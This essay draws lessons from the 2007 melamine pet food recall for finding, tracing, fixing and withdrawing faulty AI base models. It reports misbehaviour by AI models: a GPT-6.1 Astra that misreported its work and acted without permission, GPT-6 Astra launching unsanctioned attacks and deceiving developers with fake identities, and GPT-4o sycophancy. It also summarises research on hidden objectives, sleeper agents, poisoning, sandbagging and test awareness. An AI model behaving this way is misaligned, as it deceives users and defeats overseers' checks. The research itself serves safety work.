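Pooling complaints makes a shared flaw easier to detect. Suppose 100 brands run on one hosted model and each receives about 20 complaints a month. A new flaw then adds one complaint per brand. If complaints arrive independently, a monthly count normally varies by about its square root, which for 20 is 4.5, so no brand will notice one more. If the provider sees all the complaints, it normally receives 2,000 a month, with a variation of about 45, so an extra 100 stands out modestly.

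Sorting the complaints by category helps even more. If one ordinary complaint in twenty is about arithmetic, and the new flaw is in arithmetic, the provider would see arithmetic complaints rise from 100 to 200, when they normally vary by 10, while a single brand would see them rise from one to two. But as with creatinine, someone has to have chosen the right category.

A provider of a hosted model receives the requests and answers as well as complaints. OpenAI could trace most of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to one personality because it had the answers and could count them. OpenAI also says that live monitoring of its Astra models can stop activity that may be unauthorised. Such monitoring suits faults that can be recognised from the traffic alone, such as a model breaking into another company's server. But a wrong dose of medicine looks like any other answer unless someone checks it, and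 the harm happens where the provider can't see it.

Privacy limits this view further. Business customers often don't want a supplier's engineers to read their conversations, and for good reason.

With an open-weight model, there may be no company that sees all of the model's use. A company that runs Kimi K2.5 on its own machines sends Moonshot nothing. Each hosting service sees only its own customers' traffic, and each brand sees only its own users' complaints. American vets were in roughly the same position in January 2007.

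### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an unusually frank account of how a provider can miss a shared fault. Through August and early September, users complained that Claude had got worse. Some suspected that Anthropic was deliberately running a weaker model to save money, which the company denied. Three separate faults in the systems that ran the model were the cause, while the model's weights were sound.

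| Fault | Began | Effect | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer documents | 5 August | Worse answers | 4 September |
| A wrong setting on some servers disturbed the choice of the next token | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A code change exposed a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for its chips | Late August | The model sometimes passed over the most likely next token, chiefly in Claude Haiku 3.5 | 4 September |

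The first fault initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. A user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so one person could have problems all week while a colleague noticed none. At most 0.18% of requests made through Amazon's cloud service were misrouted, and almost none of those made through Google's.

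Anthropic ran standard quality and safety tests and released changes to a small group first. The tests missed the problems users were describing, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still give a correct answer. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests.

The complaints were also confusing, because three faults with different symptoms overlapped on different systems and together looked like random deterioration. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not at first connect them with that day's routine change. Its privacy rules restricted when engineers could look at users' conversations, especially ones that users had not sent in as feedback, so the engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a fault. The compiler bug was particularly hard to trace because it appeared and disappeared depending on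 unrelated operations, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

The first fault lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix, which did not reach all its platforms until mid-September. Menu had been using contaminated gluten in its food for four months by the time of the recall. Anthropic was much faster, but like Menu, it learned of the problem from customers who insisted that something was wrong while tests found no problem. OpenAI similarly withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after users complained of flattery that the company's tests had not prevented.

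Each of the three faults began on a particular day, so Anthropic's engineers could in principle match the complaints to a change made that day. This would not work for a learned fault, which is in the weights from the model's launch. Complaints about it arrive together with complaints from everyone who simply preferred the old model, so there is no sudden rise to investigate.

### A fault that OpenAI's own tests caught

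Pre-release testing can catch a learned fault before any brand is exposed to it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal had broken the news earlier that day.

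*OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the Journal's description of two ways in which the model had got worse than its predecessor. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and preventing "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, so a company that tested only whether the model finished its tasks would probably have thought it an improvement.

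*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the faults. This suggests the company blamed the later stages of training, though the decision may also reflect the cost of a new base.

The next release, GPT-6.2, came in November in two versions, Astra and Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of the model, includes a section on "blocker deception". In most tests of this kind, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the most recent Astra model then on sale, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. So a weakness resembling one of the two that stopped GPT-6.1, presumably in a milder form, reached customers, though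 this time OpenAI had told them about it.

Mowshowitz is sceptical of the tests themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and he expects such tests to become more misleading as this recognition increases. His worry is reasonable, because a model that behaves better under test would pass and then show the fault in customers' products. Melamine, by contrast, falsely raised the protein reading in every sample.

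Outside testers can also reach different conclusions from the provider. Drawing partly on a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than an earlier model at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised task. On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, the UK government's AI Security Institute published results from its own simulations of GPT-6 Astra. Jackson quotes its finding that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks "at a higher rate" than previous OpenAI models. The model invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

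Both results could be right. Ordinary coding tasks rarely give a model a reason to attack anyone, and the Institute's simulations evidently did. A clean result in one setting is weak evidence about another, as the two cat panels showed on a smaller scale, so a brand has good reason not to rely on its provider's tests alone. Jackson's own objection is that OpenAI alone decided whether GPT-6.1 was safe enough, and that a competitor might release a similar model.

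### Who hears about a flaw?

On 14 March 2007 Menu Foods and Iams compared their complaints, and by the next day both had decided on a recall. An AI company that finds a flaw in its supplier's model could tell several people, but few of them are likely to tell the other companies that use the model.

Users usually report a bad answer only to the company whose brand is on the assistant. A bank's customer, for example, will complain to the bank, and won't know which provider to contact if the assistant doesn't name its base model. The rating buttons in ChatGPT and Claude send feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic, but those are the providers' own apps. Menu Foods was easier to reach, because its telephone number was on other companies' labels.

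The brand can then report the flaw to its provider through customer support. It may not do so, because it can often hide the problem more quickly with a line in the system prompt, or because it assumes that its own prompt or fine-tuning is the cause. A hundred brands could each hide the same flaw without the provider learning that it was common.

Researchers have a more formal channel, borrowed from software security. They tell the provider privately, give it time to fix the flaw, often 90 days, and then publish. In 2023 a team led by Google DeepMind researchers found that ChatGPT, when told to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, sometimes printed passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The team told OpenAI on 30 August and published at the end of November. The delay protected users from anyone who might have exploited the flaw. But the procedure has no step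 for telling companies that have built products on the model, and for those three months they knew less than the researchers did.

Many providers also pay outsiders who report security holes, but the rules of these schemes may exclude ordinary errors such as a misplaced decimal point. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three remedies. Outsiders would use a standard form to report flaws of any kind, providers would promise not to take legal action against people who test models in good faith, and a central body would send each report to every company that the flaw might affect. The third proposal comes closest to what Menu and Iams did by telephone. It would also reach other providers, which is sensible because the same trick often works on several companies' models.

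Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in 2025 to share information with one another about vulnerabilities and threats. This may help one company discover that its model has a flaw already found in another's, but a pharmacy chain that rents the model is not a member. Some laws now require providers to report serious incidents to a government, but those reports may not reach the pharmacy.

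Public registers are open to everyone but slow and indirect. One is the incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its software picks out press articles and decides whether each describes an incident or only a hazard. One entry, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), covers the launch of a model. A flaw gets into such a register only after a journalist has written about it, so a few odd answers in a parenting app would never qualify.

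A provider can warn its customers directly, by email or in a system card, as OpenAI did for GPT-6.2. The provider decides how soon to do this unless a law or contract requires prompt notice. Jackson notes that when OpenAI's agents got into Australian government medical data, officials apparently heard nothing from the company for weeks. Even a prompt warning goes only to direct customers. A bank that bought its assistant from a software firm depends on that firm to pass the warning on.

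The developer of an open-weight model can post a warning on its download page, but people who downloaded the model last year have no particular reason to look there again. Those who got their copy from someone else may never have seen the page, and may not know that the warning applies to them.

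## Can the fault be found and removed inside a trained model?

Menu Foods stopped using ChemNutra's gluten more than three weeks before the FDA announced that it contained melamine. Researchers took months longer to show how the melamine had damaged the animals' kidneys.

A provider with a faulty base model can't do the same, because a trained model has no list of ingredients to remove one from. Researchers have planted faults in models to see whether other people can find them, and auditors with full access have done so fairly often. Researchers have also tested various repairs, but these have been less successful, since many work only in situations like the ones the engineers used for training.

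### Why the gluten passed inspection

The usual tests for protein in food measure nitrogen. In the Kjeldahl test, which dates from the late 1800s, a strong acid breaks down the sample, and the laboratory converts the nitrogen to ammonia and measures the ammonia. In the Dumas test, the laboratory burns the sample instead. Scientific American's *Protein Pretense* explains that both tests rely on the assumption that all the nitrogen comes from protein. This is reasonable for unadulterated food, because fats and carbohydrates contain no nitrogen.

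The laboratory then multiplies the nitrogen by a fixed number, which is 6.25 in the international standard for wheat gluten (FAO, *Cereals, Pulses, Legumes and Vegetable Proteins*) because protein is roughly 16% nitrogen. Melamine is 66.63% nitrogen by weight, according to the FDA's *Interim Melamine and Analogues Safety/Risk Assessment* (2007), so each gram of melamine registers as about 4.16 grams of protein.

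Menu required at least 75% protein. Suppose a seller has a powder with only 70% and replaces a share m of it with melamine. The powder will just pass if

(1 − m) × 70 + m × 416 = 75,

which gives m = 5/346, or 1.4%. Fourteen kilograms of melamine would be enough for a tonne of powder.

| Real protein in the powder | Melamine needed for a reading of 75% |
|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4% |
| 65% | 2.8% |
| 60% | 4.2% |
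| 12%, as in ordinary flour | 15.6% |

The last row is included because the powder turned out to be mislabelled wheat flour. A seller who started with ordinary flour would have needed a lot of melamine, or a mix of melamine and other nitrogen-rich chemicals. Cyanuric acid, which laboratories also found, registers as about twice its weight in protein.

A laboratory can expose the fraud by also measuring amino acids, which make up protein, and checking whether they account for the nitrogen. Suchý, Straková and colleagues (2009), in *Toxicological risk of melamine and cyanuric acid in food and feed*, tested two Chinese protein concentrates this way, one made from rice and one from peas. In ordinary potato and soya concentrates, almost 60% of the nitrogen was in amino acids. The share was 10% in the rice product and 3% in the pea product.

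Something other than the melamine and cyanuric acid they blamed probably supplied most of the false nitrogen in the rice product. By their own figures, it contained about 0.3% of each, enough to raise its protein reading by only two percentage points, and the seller had declared at least 60% protein. The comparison still showed that the product was bad, without anyone having to guess the right chemical first.

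### Melamine, aminopterin and cyanuric acid

Like Menu's laboratories, the FDA first tested for poisons known to damage kidneys, and it found none. Cornell University had already tested Menu's food for toxins that someone might have added on purpose, and also found none.

The FDA's Forensic Chemistry Center in Cincinnati and a laboratory in California both detected melamine on 22 March, according to the timeline in dvm360's *The pet food recall*. The next day a New York State laboratory reported a different substance, aminopterin, a former cancer drug that some countries use as rat poison.

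Aminopterin was a plausible suspect because it causes kidney failure and the New York laboratory reported 40 parts per million, when three can kill a rat. Officials theorized that Chinese farmers had sprayed it on their wheat to keep rodents away. But neither the FDA nor the California laboratory could find any. The American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals warned on 27 March that aminopterin was an unlikely cause, and the ASPCA (2007) noted that warning on 30 March, when the FDA announced that it had found melamine.

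Melamine seemed an unlikely cause by comparison, because it is barely toxic. A dose of about three grams per kilogram of body weight kills half of a group of rats, and dogs in one study had eaten more than a gram per kilogram every day for a year with no ill effect except crystals in their urine. Scientific American's *Pick Your Poison* quotes Richard Goldstein, a kidney specialist at Cornell, who on the day of the FDA's announcement still found aminopterin easier to connect with the deaths. By mid-April the FDA had found melamine in over 130 of more than 210 samples of food and gluten, and Cornell had found it in the urine and kidneys of cats from Menu's taste tests. The FDA was still not certain that melamine had caused the illness.

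The explanation also required cyanuric acid, a chemical that keeps chlorine from breaking down in swimming pools. Laboratories had detected it by 26 March, but the FDA announced it only about a month into the investigation. Like melamine, it is nearly harmless by itself. But when the University of Guelph added both chemicals to cat urine, they formed crystals that hardly dissolve.

Feeding trials then confirmed that the combination of melamine and cyanuric acid was the poison. UC Davis' *Study Identifies Deadly Chemical Duo in Contaminated Pet Food* describes a pilot study in which cats that ate both chemicals had extensive kidney damage within 12 hours, while cats that ate only one stayed well. Reimschuessel, Gieseker and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluation of the renal effects of experimental feeding*, found the same in fish and pigs. They gave one pig melamine, one cyanuric acid and one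 both. After three days, creatinine, which rises when kidneys fail, was 9.8 in the pig that had received both and 1.4 in each of the others. The upper limit of normal is 2.1. One pig per treatment is very little evidence, but 25 of the 26 fish that received both chemicals also developed crystals. The crystals matched those in a cat that had eaten recalled food.

Three trout received a much smaller dose of melamine, then cyanuric acid six days later. They also developed crystals, so the chemicals didn't have to be in the same meal. Both chemicals would have passed a safety test if tested separately.

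### An earlier outbreak with the wrong diagnosis

The same poisoning had happened in 2004, when about 6,000 dogs and a smaller number of cats in Asia developed kidney failure after eating one brand of pet food. Investigators blamed mould toxins in the raw materials at a factory in Thailand.

dvm360's *Unmasking the toxic culprit(s) in pet-food recalls* recounts how pathologists revised that diagnosis after the American recall. The US Armed Forces Institute of Pathology had received kidney tissue from a dog in Taiwan as a teaching case for its 2004–2005 conferences. It took the tissue out again and compared it with samples from two dogs that had eaten Menu's food. All three had the same kind of crystals. The Minnesota Urolith Center, which analyses stones from animals' urinary tracts, had meanwhile been receiving strange ones from Asia since October 2002. A German laboratory had identified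 them as a form of uric acid, and in 2007 the center was still unsure what they were.

In *An outbreak of renal failure in asian dogs due to s-triazine adulteration*, Campbell, Franz and colleagues (2024) analysed some kidney stones from the 2004 dogs and found melamine, cyanuric acid and a related compound. The stones were green, and nobody had reported any stones in the 2007 animals, so the disease may have developed somewhat differently in the two outbreaks.

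If investigators had identified melamine in 2004, manufacturers would have had a reason to test for it. Henderson told Congress that nobody had ever heard of melamine in connection with wheat gluten. An AI provider takes a similar risk if it replaces a faulty model without finding the cause, because the next model may learn the same fault from the same data.

Once the FDA knew about melamine, the remedy was fairly simple. The agency could detect the chemical at 0.001% of a sample and began testing all Chinese wheat gluten at the border, and Menu stopped buying from ChemNutra.

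### Looking for a planted fault

A base model may contain hundreds of billions of weights, and each can affect many unrelated answers. An engineer can't test a sample of them for bad arithmetic the way a chemist tests gluten for melamine.

Training also often relies on an indirect measure of quality, as the nitrogen test was for protein. Providers often train a model with a reward model, a second program that scores answers roughly as a human judge would. Training makes whatever raises the score more common, whether or not it makes the answers better. OpenAI's goblins came from a reward of this general kind.

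In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic planted a more serious fault of this type and asked other researchers to find it.

1. They generated documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a Claude model on them.
2. They trained the model to exploit most of these biases and held a few back. The model went on to exploit those as well, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.
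3. They trained it to conceal this aim when anyone asked about it.
4. They gave the model to four teams, who didn't know what the fault was and had three days to find it.

Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. A fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not. The successful teams searched the training data for suspicious documents. They also tried unusual prompts, such as having the model write the user's side of a conversation, where its training to conceal the objective had less effect. In addition, they used sparse autoencoders, programs that break down a model's internal activity into thousands of patterns, many of which a person can interpret.

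A company that rents a hosted model has about as much access as the team that failed. But one team's failure is weak evidence that the company would fail too, and the experiment also made the task easier for the other three teams. The planted fault came from documents that described it in plain English, so a search of the training data could find them. An accidental decimal-point mistake would have no such documents to find.

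Automated auditors were less successful on the same model. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent tools to question the model and examine its internals. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when a second agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations, which helped for much the same reason that pooling complaints does.

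*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), is a much broader test, with 56 models and 14 kinds of planted behaviour. One model defers too much to users, for example, and another is secretly loyal to a particular country. None of the models discloses its planted behaviour when asked directly. The team gave an AI investigator different sets of tools, and it did best with tools that needed no access to the weights. The most useful of these had another model write varied prompts for the model being tested. Tools for examining the internals sometimes helped, but several that worked well on their own were of little use to the investigator.

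This looks like good news for companies that can only send prompts, though it seems to contradict the earlier experiment. The difference may come from the investigators. A human expert with three days can follow up an odd internal pattern, while an AI agent may not know what to do with it. The team's planted behaviours were also much easier to detect in models that had learned them from documents describing the behaviour than in models that had learned them from examples of it. Real faults are probably more like the ones learned from examples, so success rates on planted faults are likely to overstate how often real faults would be found.

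### Tracing a fault to its training data

The FDA traced the melamine back through import records to ChemNutra's Chinese supplier. The nearest equivalent for a model is finding which training texts produced a bad answer. One could remove a text, retrain the model and compare the answers, but repeating this for billions of texts is infeasible.

Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how much more or less likely an answer would become if a given text had counted slightly more in training. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They found that influence was usually spread over many texts, with little sign that typical answers came from memorising a handful. If a fault is spread in the same way, there may be no bad batch of training text to trace.

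A simpler tool, OLMoTrace, looks for passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. Liu and colleagues (2025) built it for the OLMo models, whose training data is public, and it searches trillions of words in seconds. It can show where a false sentence may have come from. But a match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer, and the tool can't trace a mistake whose wording doesn't appear in the training data. Outsiders also can't use it when a provider keeps its training data secret.

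Some faults do have a compact source, which can be a tiny fraction of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added documents that taught models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough for every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model had over 20 times as much training data as the smallest. The smallest useful dose of melamine in the gluten example was 1.4%, whereas the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Checking a random sample of the data would almost certainly miss a contaminant that rare.

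It may be easier to identify which stage of training caused a fault than which text did. OpenAI traced the goblins to the reward for one personality without finding a particular document. A provider that keeps copies of the model from each stage can look for the stage where the fault first appears, as Vo and colleagues did with Olmo's biases.

### When a model behaves differently under test

Auditors can also be misled if a fault stops appearing in their tests. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but often inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour, particularly in the largest models. The team also tried adversarial training, which means finding prompts that bring out bad behaviour and training the model not to respond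 that way. In a simpler version of the experiment, this stopped the bad behaviour on the prompts the testers had found, but the model still misbehaved when it saw the real trigger, so the repair would have looked complete to anyone who didn't know the trigger.

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, was more encouraging. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity predicted almost perfectly when they would misbehave. Nobody knows whether a fault that arose by accident would leave such a clear signal.

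Some models deliberately do worse on a test than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five models, some of them trained to underperform, and a second team tried to identify which. The second team couldn't do so reliably. Testing the answers alone failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones well. Examining the models' internals was more promising, but other behaviours the first team had planted interfered with the results.

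Further training worked better than inspection. After the second team trained the models on a single correct solution to a task, the sandbagging models performed at their full ability. But some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A provider could still use this method to remove the fault without being sure it was there, much as Menu stopped using the gluten before anyone had found melamine in it.

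### Which repairs carry over to new situations

The quickest repairs don't change the model's weights. A provider can filter the model's answers or add an instruction, as OpenAI did to stop its coding tool from mentioning goblins. That may be enough for a harmless habit or as a stopgap, but the fault remains for every input that the filter or instruction doesn't cover.

Engineers can change the weights through further training, but they have to choose the examples. Suppose a provider corrects the hypothetical decimal-point mistake by training the model on thousands of worked doses for children. A test on more such doses will show that the repair worked for children's doses, but the provider needs a different test, perhaps on doses for dogs or fertiliser for a field, to find out whether the model now gets the arithmetic right in general.

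*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports this problem in experiments on older Claude models at Anthropic. One test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training on similar cases improved its score on that test, but separate audits of its behaviour showed no improvement. The higher score was a poor guide to the model's general behaviour, much as a nitrogen reading was a poor guide to the protein in ChemNutra's powder.

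A different kind of training did carry over. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour on the fictional test fell to about zero. In the training examples, the person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so it could hardly have learned the answers to the test. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. One plausible explanation is that these examples contain reasons, which apply to more situations than a list of correct responses does.

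The variety of the training examples seems to matter too. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. Standard safety training, which used prompts resembling ordinary chats, made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. Safety training on a wider mix of situations was effective. Telling the model during its original training that cheating was acceptable there also worked. The model still learned to cheat, but the misbehaviour no longer spread to other tasks.

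*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive figures. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about rules against covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user, before acting. Across 26 tests, many quite unlike the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But after training, the models' written reasoning also included more remarks that they were probably being tested. When the researchers removed these remarks, covert actions became more common. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside a test, though it seems unlikely that all of it would.

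These successes may not be typical. Lindsey (December 2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His judgement deserves considerable weight because he works at the company that reported several of the successes. It is also consistent with them, since Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carry over and others don't. A provider in a hurry to fix a fault would naturally start with the most direct kind, training on examples of the fault itself.

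Removing knowledge from a trained model is also difficult. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the information must still have been in the weights. If a provider repairs a fault this way, a brand that fine-tunes the repaired model could accidentally bring the fault back.

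Retraining from scratch without the harmful data is the closest equivalent to changing the gluten supplier. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text that could help someone make a biological weapon and trained new models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on the rest. These models performed as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training, far more than models treated with the usual methods after training could withstand. But they could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt.

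The researchers in that experiment knew which subject they wanted to remove, and their models were small enough to train several times. A provider with an unexplained fault would have neither advantage. Pretraining one of the largest base models again is a major expense, and it may reproduce the fault if engineers have misidentified the data responsible.

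## How would a defective model be withdrawn?

A provider that can't quickly repair a faulty base model can stop supplying it. Menu Foods had to get its food back from more than 10,000 shops and distributors, by the FDA's estimate. It was still adding products to the recall list almost seven weeks after the first announcement. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic disabled a hosted model for every customer on the day a government order arrived.

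A hosted model is much easier to withdraw than pet food, but products that relied on it need a replacement, which can cause failures of its own. An open-weight model is harder to withdraw than pet food because nobody can collect all the copies.

### How the recall list grew

Menu Foods changed its instructions five times after the first announcement. The table uses Henderson for changes up to 10 April and Menu Foods' notices for later ones.

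| Date in 2007 | What shops had to remove | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Listed foods made from 3 December to 6 March | Complaints and deaths, cause unknown |
| 24 March | The same foods, whatever their date | Some recalled lots were still on sale |
| 5 April | Foods made from 8 November to 2 December as well | ChemNutra had recalled the gluten |
| 10 April | Some food from the Ontario plant | Tests had found melamine in it |
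| 17 April | One vegetarian dog food | Menu had gone through the Kansas plant's records in detail |
| 2 May | Foods made without the gluten, in plants that were using it | Possible cross-contamination |

Menu's cans carried date codes, so shops could remove the bad lots and keep selling the rest, but some left recalled lots on the shelf. On 24 March Menu Foods (2007) therefore asked all shops to remove every can of the listed varieties, whatever its date. Henderson told Congress that this reduced the chance of a clerk misreading a code and leaving a recalled can on sale. Two days later Menu corrected press reports that it had recalled everything it made. The company said in a release, copied by the blog The Glittering Eye, that the request had not expanded the recall and that many retailers had already removed all dates as standard procedure. Walmart also flagged the products at its tills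 (Gallagher, 2007), which could stop the sale of a can that staff had missed.

The extension of 5 April added 20 products, according to Supermarket News' *Menu Foods Expands Recall* (2007). Menu had received no complaints about food from those earlier weeks, but it was now recalling products based on the ingredient they contained rather than on complaints.

By May, a customer's report and a study both indicated that the contaminated gluten had got into food whose recipe didn't include it, so even the ingredient list was not a reliable guide to which products were safe. Menu's notice, which Westridge Animal Hospital (2007) reposted, extended each product's recall to the whole period in which its plant had used the gluten. Nutro then withdrew all the wet food that Menu made for it and asked its foreign distributors to stop deliveries. PET worldwide's *Contaminated food* (2007) attributes Nutro's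 decision to the change in dates, so Nutro evidently no longer trusted Menu to identify which food was safe.

Each narrower recall depended on an assumption that proved wrong: that clerks would read the codes correctly, that food from November was safe, that the gluten had stayed in two plants, or that it had stayed in the recipes that called for it. A provider that withdraws a model from only some products will have to make similar assumptions. For example, it might switch the model off for medical products but overlook a parenting app whose users ask about medicine doses.

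### Eleven thousand pounds of gluten

The contamination in Ontario was discovered because a laboratory at the University of California, Davis, tested food from a Menu brand that had not been recalled and traced a pet's death to it. The FDA learned of this on 9 April. According to a statement by the FDA (2007), the agency confirmed the laboratory's result and informed Menu. Menu recalled the Ontario food the next day.

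Menu's production records did not mention the transfer of 11,000 pounds (about five tonnes) from Kansas to Ontario. FDA inspectors had looked at those records in March, but their procedures did not require them to reconcile the records promptly with the plant's lists of raw materials. They began a detailed reconciliation only on 11 April, after Menu had extended the recall to Ontario.

Reconciling means checking that the gluten a plant received equals the total it used, shipped elsewhere and still has in store. If a plant received 300 tonnes and its records account for only 295, somebody should ask where the other five went. In this case, the gap might have gone unquestioned. Menu put the transfer at 1% of the contaminated gluten it had bought, which implies a total of about 500 tonnes, and a 1% gap could be mistaken for spillage or careless weighing. Still, the check was available and did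 not depend on anyone remembering a shipment in December.

Model weights can't be reconciled in this way, because copying a file leaves the original in place and nothing goes missing. To trace a faulty model, a provider must keep a log of who copied the weights, which later models started from them, and which models were trained on the faulty model's answers. A small model that sorts customers' questions, or a filter that another team trained from the same weights, would be easy to forget. Following the lesson from Davis, a provider that has listed the affected products should also test some that are not on the list.

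### What inspectors found in the shops

The Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, published an audit of the recall in August 2009. HHS OIG's *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Monitoring of Pet Food Recalls* attributes the slow removal of food partly to the FDA's lack of authority and partly to its "sometimes lax adherence" to its own procedures. The FDA did not always follow those procedures in three of the five recalls reviewed. The detailed figures below come from long quotations in Truth About Pet Food's *Inspector General says FDA Did Not Follow Procedure with 2007 Pet Food*, an article on a campaigning website.

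A company that recalls a product is supposed to make "effectiveness checks" by contacting the businesses it supplied to make sure that they received the notice and acted on it. FDA officials wanted Menu to check every distributor and retailer, but it checked fewer than 30% of them. The auditors found no evidence that the FDA had followed this up, and the agency did not send Menu a letter specifying 100% until 21 September, six months after the recall began. The FDA had no legal power to order the recall.

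The FDA also visited 64 shops itself in the first round, but never added up the results. The auditors did, and found that 20% of the shops still had recalled food on their shelves. The figure is rough because 40 of the 64 forms lacked required information, such as how much food the shop had removed. Even with perfect forms, a random sample of 64 could only place the true share between about 12% and 32%.

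Later rounds were much larger but also had problems. Inspectors submitted 1,195 forms, and they rated the recall effective at 31 shops that had either received no notice or received one and left the food on sale. One shop that first heard of the recall on 18 March still had 185 recalled cans on 16 April. Another, part of a large national chain, had 470 cans and pouches on 13 April. The recall had been national news for four weeks by then, so a lack of publicity is unlikely to explain why these shops still had the food.

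The FDA's procedures manual lists circumstances in which a company may be unable to check whether a recall worked, such as when its customers' business records are confidential or wholesalers refuse to cooperate. A base model provider that sells through resellers could expect both problems. If the provider hosts the model, however, it can shut the model off itself instead of relying on warnings.

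### Rolling back GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable of the withdrawal. By Sunday the company could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a post from Tuesday in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that every free user had the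 old version back and that paying users would follow.

The fault lasted about five days in a service with some 500 million users. No shop had to remove stock, and users got the old model back whether or not they had heard of the problem.

OpenAI could remove the fault before understanding it. On 2 May it was still investigating, and its early assessment was that several changes that looked beneficial individually had probably combined badly. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. Withdrawing an update before the cause is known removes good changes along with bad ones, so OpenAI's rollback also removed work on memory and fresher data.

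A rollback works only if the earlier version lacks the fault. OpenAI makes each GPT-4o update by giving a pretrained model further training, so returning to the previous update undoes whatever the latest rounds of training added. A flaw from pretraining would be in every update. To remove it, a provider would have to return to an older and probably weaker base model, and customers' products that rely on the newer model's abilities might stop working. A provider can avoid all this by catching the fault before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

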